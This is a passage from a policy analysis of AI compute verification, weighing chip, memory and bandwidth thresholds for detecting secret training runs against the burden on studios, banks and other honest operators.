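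Some gaps can also be closed with little burden on honest operators. Rahman estimates that MIRI's memory limit would raise the cost of a secret run of 10^25 operations by roughly 50% and require about five times as many sites for a model of the same quality. The limit would add few honest operators to the register, since a cluster usually needs at least 17 specialized AI chips to exceed it. Rahman rates the burden on everyone else as low, the same as for a chip registry with location checks. Capping internet bandwidth would be an extreme burden.

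Scher and Thiergart take seriously the possibility that gaming cards could be pooled, since cryptocurrency miners have pooled consumer hardware before. They think whistleblowers or state intelligence would probably notice a large attempt.

### The case against

Extending the rules to more processors would mostly affect people who have nothing to do with frontier AI. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2024 estimate that more than 80% of data center power went to other work. Some of those data centers run classified government networks, which no state would readily open to inspectors. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to cases involving thousands of AI chips, partly because lower thresholds would intrude on consumer hardware. They also warn that sampling-based methods may not distinguish small violations from statistical noise.

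The burden could grow quickly with a threshold of 16 H100s. *Article V* expects this threshold to spare hobbyists, because 16 H100s cost around $500,000 in mid-2025. But 38 RTX 5090s also exceed it when measured by TPP, and an animation studio could easily own that many. Rahman says rendering farms would fall below the memory limit because gaming cards use a different kind of memory, but the speed limit would still apply if regulators decided that the cards were effectively repurposed for AI. If the rule also covered CPUs, 61 of the 128-core chips would reach the threshold, and a company could fit those in a few racks.

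A threshold low enough to cover the reference run's optimizer would be far worse, because it would have to include single servers with 840 GB of memory, which businesses commonly use for databases.

Even rules limited to advanced chips have drawn complaints. In BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), one commenter said that the previous year's rules affected tens of millions of items, each of which needed checking or marking. Another feared that small companies would block legitimate sales because they couldn't tell what the rules allowed. BIS disagreed that only a handful of experts could understand the rules, but it simplified the calculations for chips.

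### Covering processors by where they are

The same regulations contain a precedent for a broad but workable definition. They refer to extra license requirements for microprocessors that perform 5 billion operations per second or more, a speed ordinary phones now far exceed. Those requirements remain tolerable because they apply only to military uses and users.

A verification scheme could similarly cover every processor in a declared AI data center, whatever its speed, and apply size thresholds everywhere else. The data center's operator would have to declare host CPUs, storage servers and network processors, but a studio or a bank with no governed chips would have no new duties unless its cluster was very large. This would help most with optimizer offloading, because the most convenient processors for it are already inside the declared data center. The verifier would still need host attestation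 or another check to learn what those processors were doing.

For the backward pass, the threshold outside declared data centers could be much higher than MIRI's. If regulators applied November's limit of 12 million TPP to clusters of any kind of processor, it would cover those with more than about 1,800 RTX 5090s or 2,900 of the 128-core CPUs. Cloud companies would certainly have to register, but most other businesses would not. An operator with 92,000 gaming cards could stay below the limit only by spreading them over more than 50 sites. Each site would then have to receive about 12 TB/s of activations to support the governed chips' forward passes.
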